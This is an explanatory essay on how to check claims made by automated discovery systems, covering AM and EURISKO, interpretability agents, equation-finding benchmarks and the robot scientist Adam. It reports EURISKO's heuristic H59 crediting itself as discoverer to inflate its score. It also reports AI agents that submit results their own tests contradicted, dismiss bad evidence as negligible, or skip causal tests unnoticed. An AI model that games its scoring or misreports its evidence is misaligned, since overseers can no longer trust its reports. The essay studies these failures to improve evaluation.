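It is still unclear whether the programs will repeat their discoveries. White_Flame reports no new run in which AM found the primes or EURISKO designed a winning fleet. According to the notes on the AM files, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one of the main files is much newer than the others, and a rerun may need an older version. A program assembled from the newest files might succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the AM of 1976. Even a perfect copy of EURISKO's code would leave out Lenat's regular reviews.

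### When the model already knows the answer

Lenat's knowledge entered AM through the rules and concepts he wrote. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include a published answer to the question an agent is investigating.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They had their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, explain six circuits that human researchers had already explained.

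| Task | What the language model must predict | Components | Roles in the published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | Who receives the drink from John | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | The same | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | A later year than the one given | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | The letters of an acronym | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list | 27 heads | 3 |
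| Entity tracking | Which object is in a given box | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent received 20 example prompts and the list of components. For each component, it made an average of 14 tool calls over four or five rounds before giving its explanation. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles. To score the explanations, the team had GPT-5 match each one to a role in the published work.

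For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results for each component and had it write an explanation in one pass. The agent did no better overall than this one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently.

The agent's experiments may have been useful despite the tie. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot system couldn't do, but the score didn't take this into account. The matching was also quite easy on some tasks, where there were only two published roles to choose from and a judge that picked at random would be right half the time.

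Another possibility is that both systems had already learned some of the answers in training. The team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments or use the web. Claude named the paper that described the circuit, listed its attention heads by layer and number, and explained what each group does. For example, it correctly identified head 9 in layer 9 as a "name mover", which copies the right name to the end of the sentence. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit.

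This would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, though one from the one-shot system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Claude also didn't get perfect scores, despite knowing the circuit. The recital shows that Claude could have answered from memory without anyone noticing, but it doesn't prove that Claude did so.

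The recollections weren't reliable either. Claude listed heads 0.1 and 0.10 as detecting repeated words, while GPT-5 gave them as examples of heads that attend to the previous word. Disagreements like this could help an investigator, because if an agent's explanation repeats a mistake from its model's recollection and the experiments don't support it, the mistake probably came from memory.

Claude could also guess the explanation. In the entity-tracking task, prompts list what is in several boxes and then ask about one of them. Claude said every time that it didn't recognise the circuit for this task, but it often proposed a process much like the published one, in which the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question and retrieves the object. Anyone might suggest the same after thinking about the task for a minute. When an explanation can be guessed from the task, getting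 it right is weak evidence of discovery, even if the model proposing it has never read the answer.

### Scrambling the evidence

To find out how much the systems relied on their experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the indirect-object experiments. They mixed each real result with a randomly reordered copy of itself:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

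The system receives the real results when α is 0 and only scrambled ones when α is 1. Accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped substantially for both the agent and the one-shot system.

Because α is a weight in a mixture, every real result is still present at α = 0.7, but at reduced strength. Claude's good performance there therefore doesn't show that it worked from memory with 70% of its evidence missing. Suppose that a prompt has ten words, and that a head puts 0.91 of its attention on "Mary", the correct answer, and 0.01 on each of the others. In the scrambled copy, the 0.91 falls on "store". In other prompts it falls on other words, so the errors average out over many prompts. The numbers below are for this invented case.

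| α | "Mary" in this prompt | "store" in this prompt | Correct name, average over many prompts | Each other word, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At 0.7, "store" gets more than twice as much attention as "Mary" in this prompt. But over many prompts, the correct name still gets nearly five times as much as any other word, so a system that compares prompts could recover the pattern without remembering anything. At 0.9 the correct name's lead is much smaller, and at 1 it disappears.

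Claude's accuracy may therefore have held steady up to 0.7 because it filled the gaps from memory, or because it found the real pattern despite the noise. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy dropped above 0.7, and a system that only recited the published answer would have continued to do well even with completely scrambled results. But Claude might still have used its memory while the evidence seemed to agree with it, and abandoned it when the two conflicted.

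Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help decide between the two explanations. If accuracy also held steady up to 0.7 there, Claude would have to be detecting the pattern despite the noise, or guessing well.

### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the disagreements between the agent and the published work turned out to come from problems in the published work. Earlier researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

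That 42% is probably far above chance, so the label had some basis. The label may also fit better on the indirect-object prompts for which the researchers had proposed it. But a reader who took it literally would expect a much higher figure.

The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. The published explanation describes 40 of its heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it. The team tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples, and one head did so in 2%. When the team used the logit lens to see what each head promoted, several favoured a wrong object from the list about 60% of the time. In this case, both the agent and the one-shot system had raised doubts.

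These cases make a high score against published work harder to interpret in both directions. An agent that repeats "previous-token head" from memory gets full marks, while an agent that looks at the data and disagrees loses them. They are also some of the best evidence that the agent had found something itself, because it could hardly have remembered a correction that nobody had published. (Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure of how well components are grouped that doesn't use published answers at all.)

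### Equations that a model can't simply recite

Researchers who use language models to find equations have the same problem and more experience designing tests around it. A common test uses 100 physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, which probably appear many times in models' training data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, propose equations for these problems. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like remembering an equation than gradually working one out from data.

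They then built 239 problems designed to make recall harder. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation so that a different variable had to be predicted. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, usually gives the force between two masses:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

A rearranged problem could ask for the distance instead:

r = √(Gm₁m₂/F)

They left out any rearranged equation that a model could produce without seeing the data.

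The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In a chemistry problem, for example, a reaction's rate might depend on the concentration A through a standard term, −kA, and an unfamiliar one, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether each combination was new, and two human experts checked that the results were plausible.

The best system found the right form of the equation in 31.5% of the rearranged problems and 28.1% of those with invented terms. These figures are dated because the strongest models in the comparison were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable. The design of the test is still useful, especially a control in which Shojaee and colleagues asked the models for equations without showing them any data. GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the rearranged problems right this way. With the invented terms, it got none right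 in chemistry, biology or materials science, and 4.5% in physics. So the invented terms blocked recall better than the rearrangements did, although neither blocked it completely.

This makes sense because a model that has memorised Newton's law needs only a little algebra to solve it for r. *A-SR* (2026), which describes a newer system tested on the same problems, also notes that rearranged equations can contain recognisable pieces and that problem descriptions can give hints. But its system deliberately uses a language model's scientific knowledge to propose better equations.

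Whether it matters that a model partly remembered a result depends on what the result is for. A chemist who just needs a correct equation has no reason to mind. But someone deciding whether to trust an interpretability agent on a new network should mind, because there is no published explanation of that network to remember, so a score that depends on recall would overstate how well the agent will do.

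### Tracing an explanation to its source

The easiest check is to copy the control in LLM-SRBench. Before reading an agent's explanation, a reader can ask the underlying model for one several times, using the same prompts but no experimental results. Any part of the agent's explanation that also appears in these answers could have come from memory or a good guess. The rest is more likely to have come from the experiments. For example, the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* concluded that head 9.9 works for human names but not for companies. Claude didn't mention that restriction when it recited the circuit, so the restriction is more likely to have come from an experiment, which a reader can look for in the log.

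It is better to test an agent on an unpublished circuit. Researchers can train a network themselves or use one released after the agent's training data ended. If only a famous network is available, they can renumber the attention heads within each layer, which doesn't change what the network computes. An agent that has memorized "9.9 is a name mover" will then label the wrong head. It may still have memorized that the circuit contains name movers, and none of these measures prevents guessing, so it helps to include some tasks that the network solves in an unexpected way.

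Instead of adding noise to the evidence, researchers can tell the agent that it is studying one head but secretly give it the results for another. An agent that follows its evidence should describe the second head. If it describes the published role of the first, it is reciting from memory. This avoids the ambiguity in the noise test, because the substituted results are clear and support a different answer.

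These checks require a full log of every prompt, experiment and result, including those from abandoned runs. The log should also include any web searches the agent made and anything people did, such as choosing the best of several runs, rewording a label or deleting a hypothesis. If Lenat had kept a list of the heuristics he deleted from EURISKO, someone could now run the recovered program with and without those deletions and replace his 60/40 estimate with a measurement.

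## Checking how the hypothesis was tested

Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast genes, left the kind of record that Lenat's programs lacked. *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* includes a separate set of files for each gene Adam investigated. The files connect about 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to Adam's conclusions, so a reader can look up what Adam measured and ask whether any result could have counted against the hypothesis. The same question applies to interpretability agents, which now seem to fail more often at testing hypotheses than at thinking of them.

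### How Adam tested a gene

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in a cell, and the cell builds it from the instructions in a gene. Biologists believed that certain reactions took place in yeast but didn't know which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. They call these orphan enzymes, and Adam's job was to find the missing genes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it worked:

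1. Search a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes with no known gene.
2. Find genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms, then look for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each match is a hypothesis.
3. Use the model to deduce which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain that lacks the gene.
4. Grow that strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient, in many copies.
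5. Fit a smooth curve to each set of growth measurements and test whether the nutrient affected the two strains differently.
6. Add the conclusion to the model and start again.

Step 4 needs all four combinations because a nutrient may help any yeast to grow, and a strain with a missing gene may grow slowly for any number of reasons. Here is the comparison with invented growth rates:

| Strain | Without nutrient | With nutrient | Gain |
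|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yeast | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Missing the gene | 6 | 11 | 5 |

The extra gain of 3 supports the hypothesis. If both strains had gained 2, the nutrient would have been acting only as food, and the hypothesis would have failed the test even though the second strain grew more slowly throughout.

An earlier version of the system also chose which experiment to run next. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the aim was to identify all the genes at the lowest total cost. The program worked out what each remaining hypothesis predicted for each possible experiment. If they all predict the same result, even a cheap experiment wastes money because it can't distinguish between them.

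Suppose 16 genes are equally likely to be the right one. Experiments that check one gene at a time cost £10 each, and experiments that eliminate half of the remaining genes cost £15. Checking one at a time takes an average of about 8.4 experiments, or £84. Halving takes four, or £60, so the more expensive experiments cost less in total. In a trial on a well-understood part of yeast metabolism, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

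People still decided what kinds of experiment were possible. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports that biologists designed Adam's basic experimental format, including the growth conditions. Kramer and colleagues write that every robot scientist they know of is limited to a small set of standard experiments.

### What the growth tests could not rule out

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports these results:

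| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by the growth tests, with no earlier evidence | 12 |
| Already well supported in the literature | 6 |
| Confirmed by the growth tests, but probably for the wrong reason | 1 |
| Not confirmed | 1 |

Adam had treated the six well-supported cases as open because its database was incomplete. This mistake gave the team a positive control, a set of hypotheses that a working test should confirm. Adam's test confirmed five of the six. The sixth had a P value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) of 0.14, above the usual threshold of 0.05. So Adam's test could miss a true hypothesis, and a failure to confirm a hypothesis doesn't refute it.

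The team then checked three hypotheses by hand. They purified the protein that each gene codes for and measured whether it carried out the reaction, and all three did. This is a much more direct test than measuring growth, because a protein that doesn't carry out the reaction fails the test whatever else the gene does. But one of the three hypotheses was among the six that already had support, so the team checked only two of the 12 new conclusions this way.

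Adam's mistake concerned a gene called BCY1. Adam concluded that it codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The evidence looked excellent: Adam had tested 11 nutrients, and the P value was below 0.0001. However, BCY1 was already known to code for part of a protein kinase, a kind of enzyme that regulates others, and losing it could disturb growth in the same way. Adam's model contained reactions but had no means of expressing control by kinases, so Adam could neither propose this explanation nor choose a nutrient that would separate it from its own. (Sparkes and colleagues add that BCY1 may do both jobs.)

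The two new conclusions that passed the manual check had P values of 0.008 and 0.033, among the four weakest of the twelve. A P value indicates how strong the evidence is that the strains grew differently, but it doesn't show why they did. BCY1's P value was very low because the gene does affect growth.

### HYVE's loop

HYVE, the agent that assigns roles to the parts of a circuit, runs a similar loop on neural networks. Adam designed each experiment within a fixed format, whereas HYVE can also choose what kind of intervention to make, and it writes the code itself. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes three stages for each component:

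- **Observe:** plan and run measurements of the component's activity, without interfering with it.
- **Hypothesise:** make one claim about what the component does.
- **Validate:** plan an intervention, write down the result to expect if the claim is right, run it, and decide whether the claim is supported or refuted. An ambiguous result should count as a refutation.

After a refutation, HYVE tries again, taking the failed claim into account. It makes up to three attempts per component. If none succeeds, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, even if its test has just rejected that hypothesis. Anyone using the output therefore needs to know which explanations passed.

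To find out how well this works, HYVE's developers built AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles are known. Each transformer was compiled from a RASP program. Further training made its weights look more like an ordinary network's while keeping each component's role the same. The circuits are obscure enough that an agent is unlikely to recall a published explanation.

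One of these networks reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, observed that the first MLP layer's activity was very different for "x" than for other letters, and hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's activity at a position that held an "x" with the activity for "c", and then did the reverse. The output changed almost exactly as if the letters themselves had been exchanged (97% and 99% of the full effect). This result would be very unlikely if the layer did some other job.

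The network's second component is an attention head that averages the "x" signals from all the positions so far. HYVE's hypothesis was that the head collects these signals and computes the running fraction. The planned test was to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the answers got worse. They should get worse if the hypothesis is true, but also if the head matters in almost any other way.

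One description of this head wrongly added that it attends more to "x" than to other letters. On "c, x, a", equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, the right answer. If "x" got twice as much attention as each of the other letters, the result would be 1/2. The planned test couldn't have caught this error, but reading the head's attention weights would have.

### Good plans and working code

The developers ran HYVE with four language models. The first row of results gives the share of components that received the correct role tag out of five possible tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects something. Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the English descriptions from all four, and the lower of their two scores counted.

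| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags right | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could come close to Qwen's 67% without running any experiments. In this benchmark, every attention head is either an aggregator or a router, and 32 of the 43 are aggregators. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are mappers. An agent that called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 64% right.

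The task scores are also weak evidence about mechanisms. HYVE receives examples of each network's inputs and outputs, with instructions to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. It can therefore describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood every component. Of the three measures, the quality of the descriptions is the best evidence about mechanisms, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

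HYVE's hypotheses were mostly sensible. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater judged whether each hypothesis followed from HYVE's observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94. Two raters then judged whether the planned experiments would really test the hypotheses. On the same scale, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. (The raters often disagreed about the plans, so small differences mean little.)

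GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but had the most trouble running them. Nearly half of its code failed, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker. Common bugs included misusing the software library and miscounting positions because of the marker at the start of each text. Miscounting worries me more than a crash would, because the code can run to the end and still measure the wrong position.

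The developers also removed the validation stage to see how much it contributed. The share of tasks described correctly fell by 14 points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. A model can often guess the right answer without a causal test, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent ran one.

An agent may skip the causal test if its workflow doesn't require one. The developers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same information on 31 of the networks but didn't impose HYVE's workflow. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still described about 77% of the tasks correctly, as many as HYVE did with the same model, so someone who read only the final answers would have had no reason to suspect that about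 half of them lacked a causal test.

### A circuit with backups

Small networks built from programs are tidier than ordinary language models, so HYVE's developers also tried it on a circuit in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The circuit adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=", and has ten components, including five attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt. The developers also kept four late components that look important through the logit lens but make almost no difference when removed.

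With Claude, HYVE explained 8 of the 10 components correctly and 2 partly. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. With Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, it got 1 right and 7 wrong. Gemini often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as proof that the component produced the answer. Such signals can be misleading. Under the logit lens, the correct sum was among the last MLP layer's top five tokens on 57% of the prompts, but the model still got 99% of the sums right with that layer's output removed.

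Claude's work on one head, number 1 in layer 16, is a good example of a refutation that led somewhere. HYVE saw that the head attended mainly to the third number, C, and claimed that it was the main carrier of C. If so, removing it should have caused many wrong sums. It caused none, so HYVE dropped the claim and proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads that carry C were missing. It removed all three and accuracy fell further, as predicted. The developers' own measurements show the pattern:

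| Heads removed | Sums still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | 75% |
| Layer 15, heads 3 and 31 | 41% |
| Layer 15, heads 3 and 31, and layer 16, head 1 | 12% |

Yeast has the same problem. Sparkes and colleagues suggest that some of the genes Adam investigated had gone unidentified for so long partly because duplicate genes had kept overlapping functions. If one copy can stand in for another, deleting either may change very little.

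Removing a single part is therefore a fair way to test whether the network needs it, but not a good way to test whether that part can do the job. The developers classified the four late components as redundant in their reference answer, but they tested them largely in isolation, so some could also be backups.

### One feature among 131,072

HYVE starts from a known component and looks for its role. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the problem by giving agents a concept, such as cats or Portuguese, and asking them to find the SAE feature that best represents it. The agents searched dictionaries of 131,072 features from Google's model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ten agents each tried all 20 tasks three times.

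An agent could write up to 64 texts per request and ask either which features were most active on them or how active particular features were. It then submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared its choice with a reference feature, which they call the expert, on texts the agent hadn't seen. Two of their scores matter most here:

- **Selectivity:** how reliably the feature is more active on texts that express the concept than on others, including confusable ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.
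- **Steering:** how much more of the concept appears in Gemma's answers when the feature's direction is added. The comparison is with ordinary answers and with answers after adding a random direction of the same size, whichever shows more of the concept.

The best selectivity score was 92.91, by Kimi K3, against 98.92 for the expert. If someone picked one text with the concept and one without, Kimi's feature would be more active on the one with the concept about 96% of the time, and the expert's over 99% of the time. The models did much worse on steering, where the best score was 31.47, by Grok 4.6, against 57.75 for the expert.

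Tan and colleagues chose most of the expert features with the help of the same texts they later used for scoring, which gave the expert an advantage on selectivity. The agents' interface reported only activity, so they couldn't steer Gemma before submitting a feature. Their low steering scores therefore show that picking a feature by its activity is a poor way to find one that steers, not that the agents would be bad at testing causes.

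The random direction makes the steering test strong, because without it a feature could get credit for changes that any equally large disturbance would cause. But the score measures only how much of the concept appears, so a useless answer can still score well. With one of the features that agents chose for property listings, 52.5% of Gemma's answers were broken or badly repetitive.

### The cat feature

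In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was very active on a sentence about a cat. It then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but have nothing to do with the animal.

| Text | First candidate | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| A cat sleeping on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

The other phrases separated the two features, which the cat sentence alone couldn't do. Opus 5 rejected its first candidate and chose the expert feature. Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected feature only detects the letters "cat".

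That conclusion probably goes too far. The rejected feature, number 19127, also appears in Kimi K3's search for a Portuguese feature, which used the same layer. Kimi recorded an activity of 35.33 on an English passage about shopping at a market and 39.75 on a Spanish version, and neither passage contains "cat". If both tasks used the same dictionary, as the benchmark's description implies, the feature responds to something much broader. Opus 5's phrases were a good test of whether the feature represents cats, but they couldn't show whether it detects the letters "cat" because every phrase contained them.

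### The Portuguese feature

Opus 5 did worse on Portuguese, although it again designed a sensible test. It wrote a passage in Portuguese and translated it into Spanish and English. A feature for Portuguese should be active on the original and nearly inactive on the translations. Kimi ran the same kind of test with its own passage.

| Version of the passage | Feature Opus 5 submitted | Feature Kimi K3 submitted |
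|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 3.81 | 26.33 |
| Spanish | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| English | 4.50 | 0.00 |

Opus 5's feature was more active on the English version than on the Portuguese one. This was evidence against the hypothesis, but Opus 5 submitted the feature anyway. Opus 5 scored 41.7 for selectivity and 0 for steering, while Kimi found the expert feature and scored 100 for selectivity and 85 for steering.

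Opus 5's choice had some basis. Its feature was clearly more active on five of the eight new Portuguese sentences than on any control text. The feature may respond to something common in Portuguese rather than to the language itself. But the agent's own results contained the evidence against its claim.

Other agents failed because they hadn't run the right test. In one round of the Portuguese task, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the same feature. GPT-5.6 Sol also considered that feature, but chose a different one after measuring it at 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings and 0.00 on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. Sol's feature scored 88.75 for steering, while the feature the other three submitted scored 0. Testing on translations of a single passage would not have exposed the problem, because the topic stays the same.

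In a task about clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2's feature was strongly active (70.25) on a patient's history that mentioned no symptoms. GLM-5.2 dismissed this bad result as negligible in its report. When Tan and colleagues added the feature's direction and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma replied that it was a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. This reply fits a feature for the style of medical notes at least as well as one for symptoms.

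Running more experiments didn't reliably help. Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per task and Kimi only 39, but Kimi had the highest overall score.

### Finding the test that matters

An agent's log may contain dozens of experiments that agree with its explanation, but an experiment is evidence against a rival explanation only if the rival predicts a different result.

| Claim | Test that could not refute it | Rival that also passes | Test that could |
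|---|---|---|---|
| BCY1 codes for glutaminase | Growth with different nutrients | The gene regulates other enzymes | Purify the protein and look for the reaction |
| A head attends more to "x" | Replace its output with the average | It attends equally to every letter | Read its attention weights |
| A late layer produces the sum | The logit lens | The sum is present, but later steps don't need this layer | Remove the layer, alone and together with possible backups |
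| A feature detects the letters "cat" | Words that contain "cat" | It is active on a wide range of text | Ordinary sentences without those letters |
| A feature represents Portuguese | One passage and its translations | It responds to part of that passage | Portuguese texts on other topics |

The Portuguese case shows why the reader should then compare the agent's verdict with the numbers. HYVE's format makes this easier because it requires the agent to state the expected result before running the experiment. If the log has no such prediction, the agent may have decided what the result meant after seeing it. The reader should also check whether the code ran, whether it measured the intended position, and whether the final explanation passed a test or was only the one left when the attempts ran out.

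If the decisive test is missing, asking the agent to run it is usually worthwhile. HYVE's full investigation of a small circuit cost between $0.40 and $1.76 with the three commercial models, so one more experiment costs very little.

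## Checking what the score rewards

Lenat's program EURISKO gave each heuristic, and everything else it worked on, a "worth" from 0 to 1,000. Other things being equal, it preferred to run heuristics of high worth. It also recorded where each new concept came from. The journalist George Johnson describes how these records all named Lenat at first, but more and more of them named one of EURISKO's own heuristics as the program ran.

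One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it did so well. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because EURISKO's rules could access all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally moved a small part of the program into protected code that the rest couldn't change.

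Protecting the score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. EURISKO had a rule that favoured replacing a function with one that often did the same job using fewer resources. It found that EQ, a Lisp test for whether two things are the same object in memory, was faster than EQUAL, which tests whether they have the same contents, so it began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few of these changes improved the code, but most introduced bugs.

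### A score for laws of motion

Schmidt and Lipson had a harder scoring problem in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They used motion tracking to record a pendulum, masses sliding between springs, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which can move chaotically. Their program searched mainly for formulas whose value stays the same during the motion, as energy does. It started with random formulas, altered and recombined them, and kept those that scored best. They reported that it found energy laws and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

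BACON measured how nearly constant a formula is. If a program looked only for constancy, its results would fill up with formulas that are constant for reasons unrelated to the motion, because there are infinitely many of them. For example, sin²*x* + cos²*x* is always 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) barely changes when *x* is small.

Schmidt and Lipson instead required a formula to predict how the variables change relative to one another. Suppose a mass on a spring has position *x* and velocity *v*, and its acceleration is always −4*x*. When *x* = 1 and *v* = 2, the position is changing at a rate of 2 and the velocity at a rate of −4, so the measured ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, ignoring the sign. A formula *f* predicts this ratio too. If *f* is to stay constant, any change in it caused by *v* must cancel the change caused by *x*, so the ratio should be:

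(rate at which *f* changes with *v*) / (rate at which *f* changes with *x*)

For the energy formula, *v*² + 4*x*², this is 2*v*/8*x* = 4/8 = 0.5, which matches the measurement.

| Formula | Constant during the motion? | Predicted ratio at *x* = 1, *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *v*² + 4*x*² | Yes | 0.5 |
| *v*² + *x*² | No | 2 |
| sin²*x* + cos²*x* | Yes | 0/0, so no prediction |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) | Almost | 0 |

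The score is the average over all the measurements of

−log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|)

so a perfect formula scores 0 and all others score less. This is a clever solution, and for two variables it works.

People still made many of the decisions. Schmidt and Lipson say that the choice of variables steers what the program finds. Given only the pendulum's positions, it found the equation of a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found equations of motion. The choice of recordings also mattered. Given only data from the double pendulum's fast, chaotic motion, the program settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is only approximately true for that motion.

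The program also needed some preference for short formulas. The supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, points out that a polynomial of order 1,000 can fit any 1,000 points perfectly. The program therefore returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and a person picked one. In every experiment, accuracy suddenly jumped at a certain length, and the formula at that point was an exact law, which made the choice less arbitrary. Some later programs put the trade-off into the score. For example, Kramer and colleagues describe how AI Feynman 2.0 balances a formula's error against its complexity.

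### A score that every formula passes

The double pendulum has four variables, two angles and two angular velocities, so the simple ratio is no longer enough. When one variable changes, the others may change with it. The supplement deals with this by picking a pair of variables, *x* and *y*, and using the measured ratios to allow for the dependence between them. If *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ are the rates at which *f* changes with *x* alone and with *y* alone, the two quantities to compare become:

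A = *f*ᵧ + *f*ₓ × (d*x*/d*y*)

B = *f*ₓ + *f*ᵧ × (d*y*/d*x*)

The predicted ratio is A/B. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that this score is useless. Multiplying B by d*x*/d*y* gives A, because d*x*/d*y* times d*y*/d*x* is 1. So for any formula *f*, A/B equals d*x*/d*y*, the measured ratio that was used to compute the prediction.

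The spring shows the effect, although Schmidt and Lipson used the simpler ratio for systems with two variables. With the signs restored, the measured d*x*/d*v* is −0.5 and d*v*/d*x* is −2. Take the wrong formula, *v*² + *x*², which changes with *v* at a rate of 4 and with *x* at a rate of 2. Then A = 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3 and B = 2 + 4 × (−2) = −6, and A/B = −0.5, a perfect match. (The right formula gives 0/0.)

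In the supplement's worked example for the double pendulum's energy, Schmidt and Lipson simplify the predicted ratio and find that it equals the measured one. They present this as confirmation that the method works, but any other formula would also have passed this check.

But the program did find correct laws, which it couldn't have done with a score that treats all formulas alike. Hillar and Sommer therefore suspect that the code used a different score from the published one, probably the simple ratio applied to one pair of variables at a time. They argue that this score would build physics into the search. With one choice of sign, a high score for a position and its velocity follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. With the other sign, a high score amounts to Newton's second law in simple systems. If Hillar and Sommer are right, the claim that the program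 used no prior knowledge of physics is false.

The proof is correct, and anyone can check the algebra in a few lines. The second argument is weaker. With a single position and velocity, the condition follows from calculus alone and holds for any quantity that stays constant, so it involves no physics. With several positions and velocities, the condition is stricter than constancy, because each pair has to balance separately, not just the total. Energy can satisfy this stricter condition because of Hamilton's equations, so the criticism is stronger here. But Hillar and Sommer's version of those equations treats velocity as momentum. That works for masses on an air track, with suitable units, but not for a double pendulum, so their reconstruction doesn't obviously explain the program's most famous result.

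*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected the comment. A bibliography of the field lists an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* still repeats the original claim that the algorithm works without prior knowledge of physics.

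### Scoring a label by what it predicts

Explanation scores for neural networks rest on a similar idea, that a good label should predict something measurable. OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons used a method called simulation:

1. Give a language model the label and a passage of text, without the neuron's activations.
2. Have the model predict how active the neuron is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
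3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the activations predicted from the label rise and fall perfectly with the neuron's actual activations, and one near 0 means that the label doesn't help predict them. OpenAI calculated its scores on a mix of passages that activate the neuron strongly and passages chosen at random.

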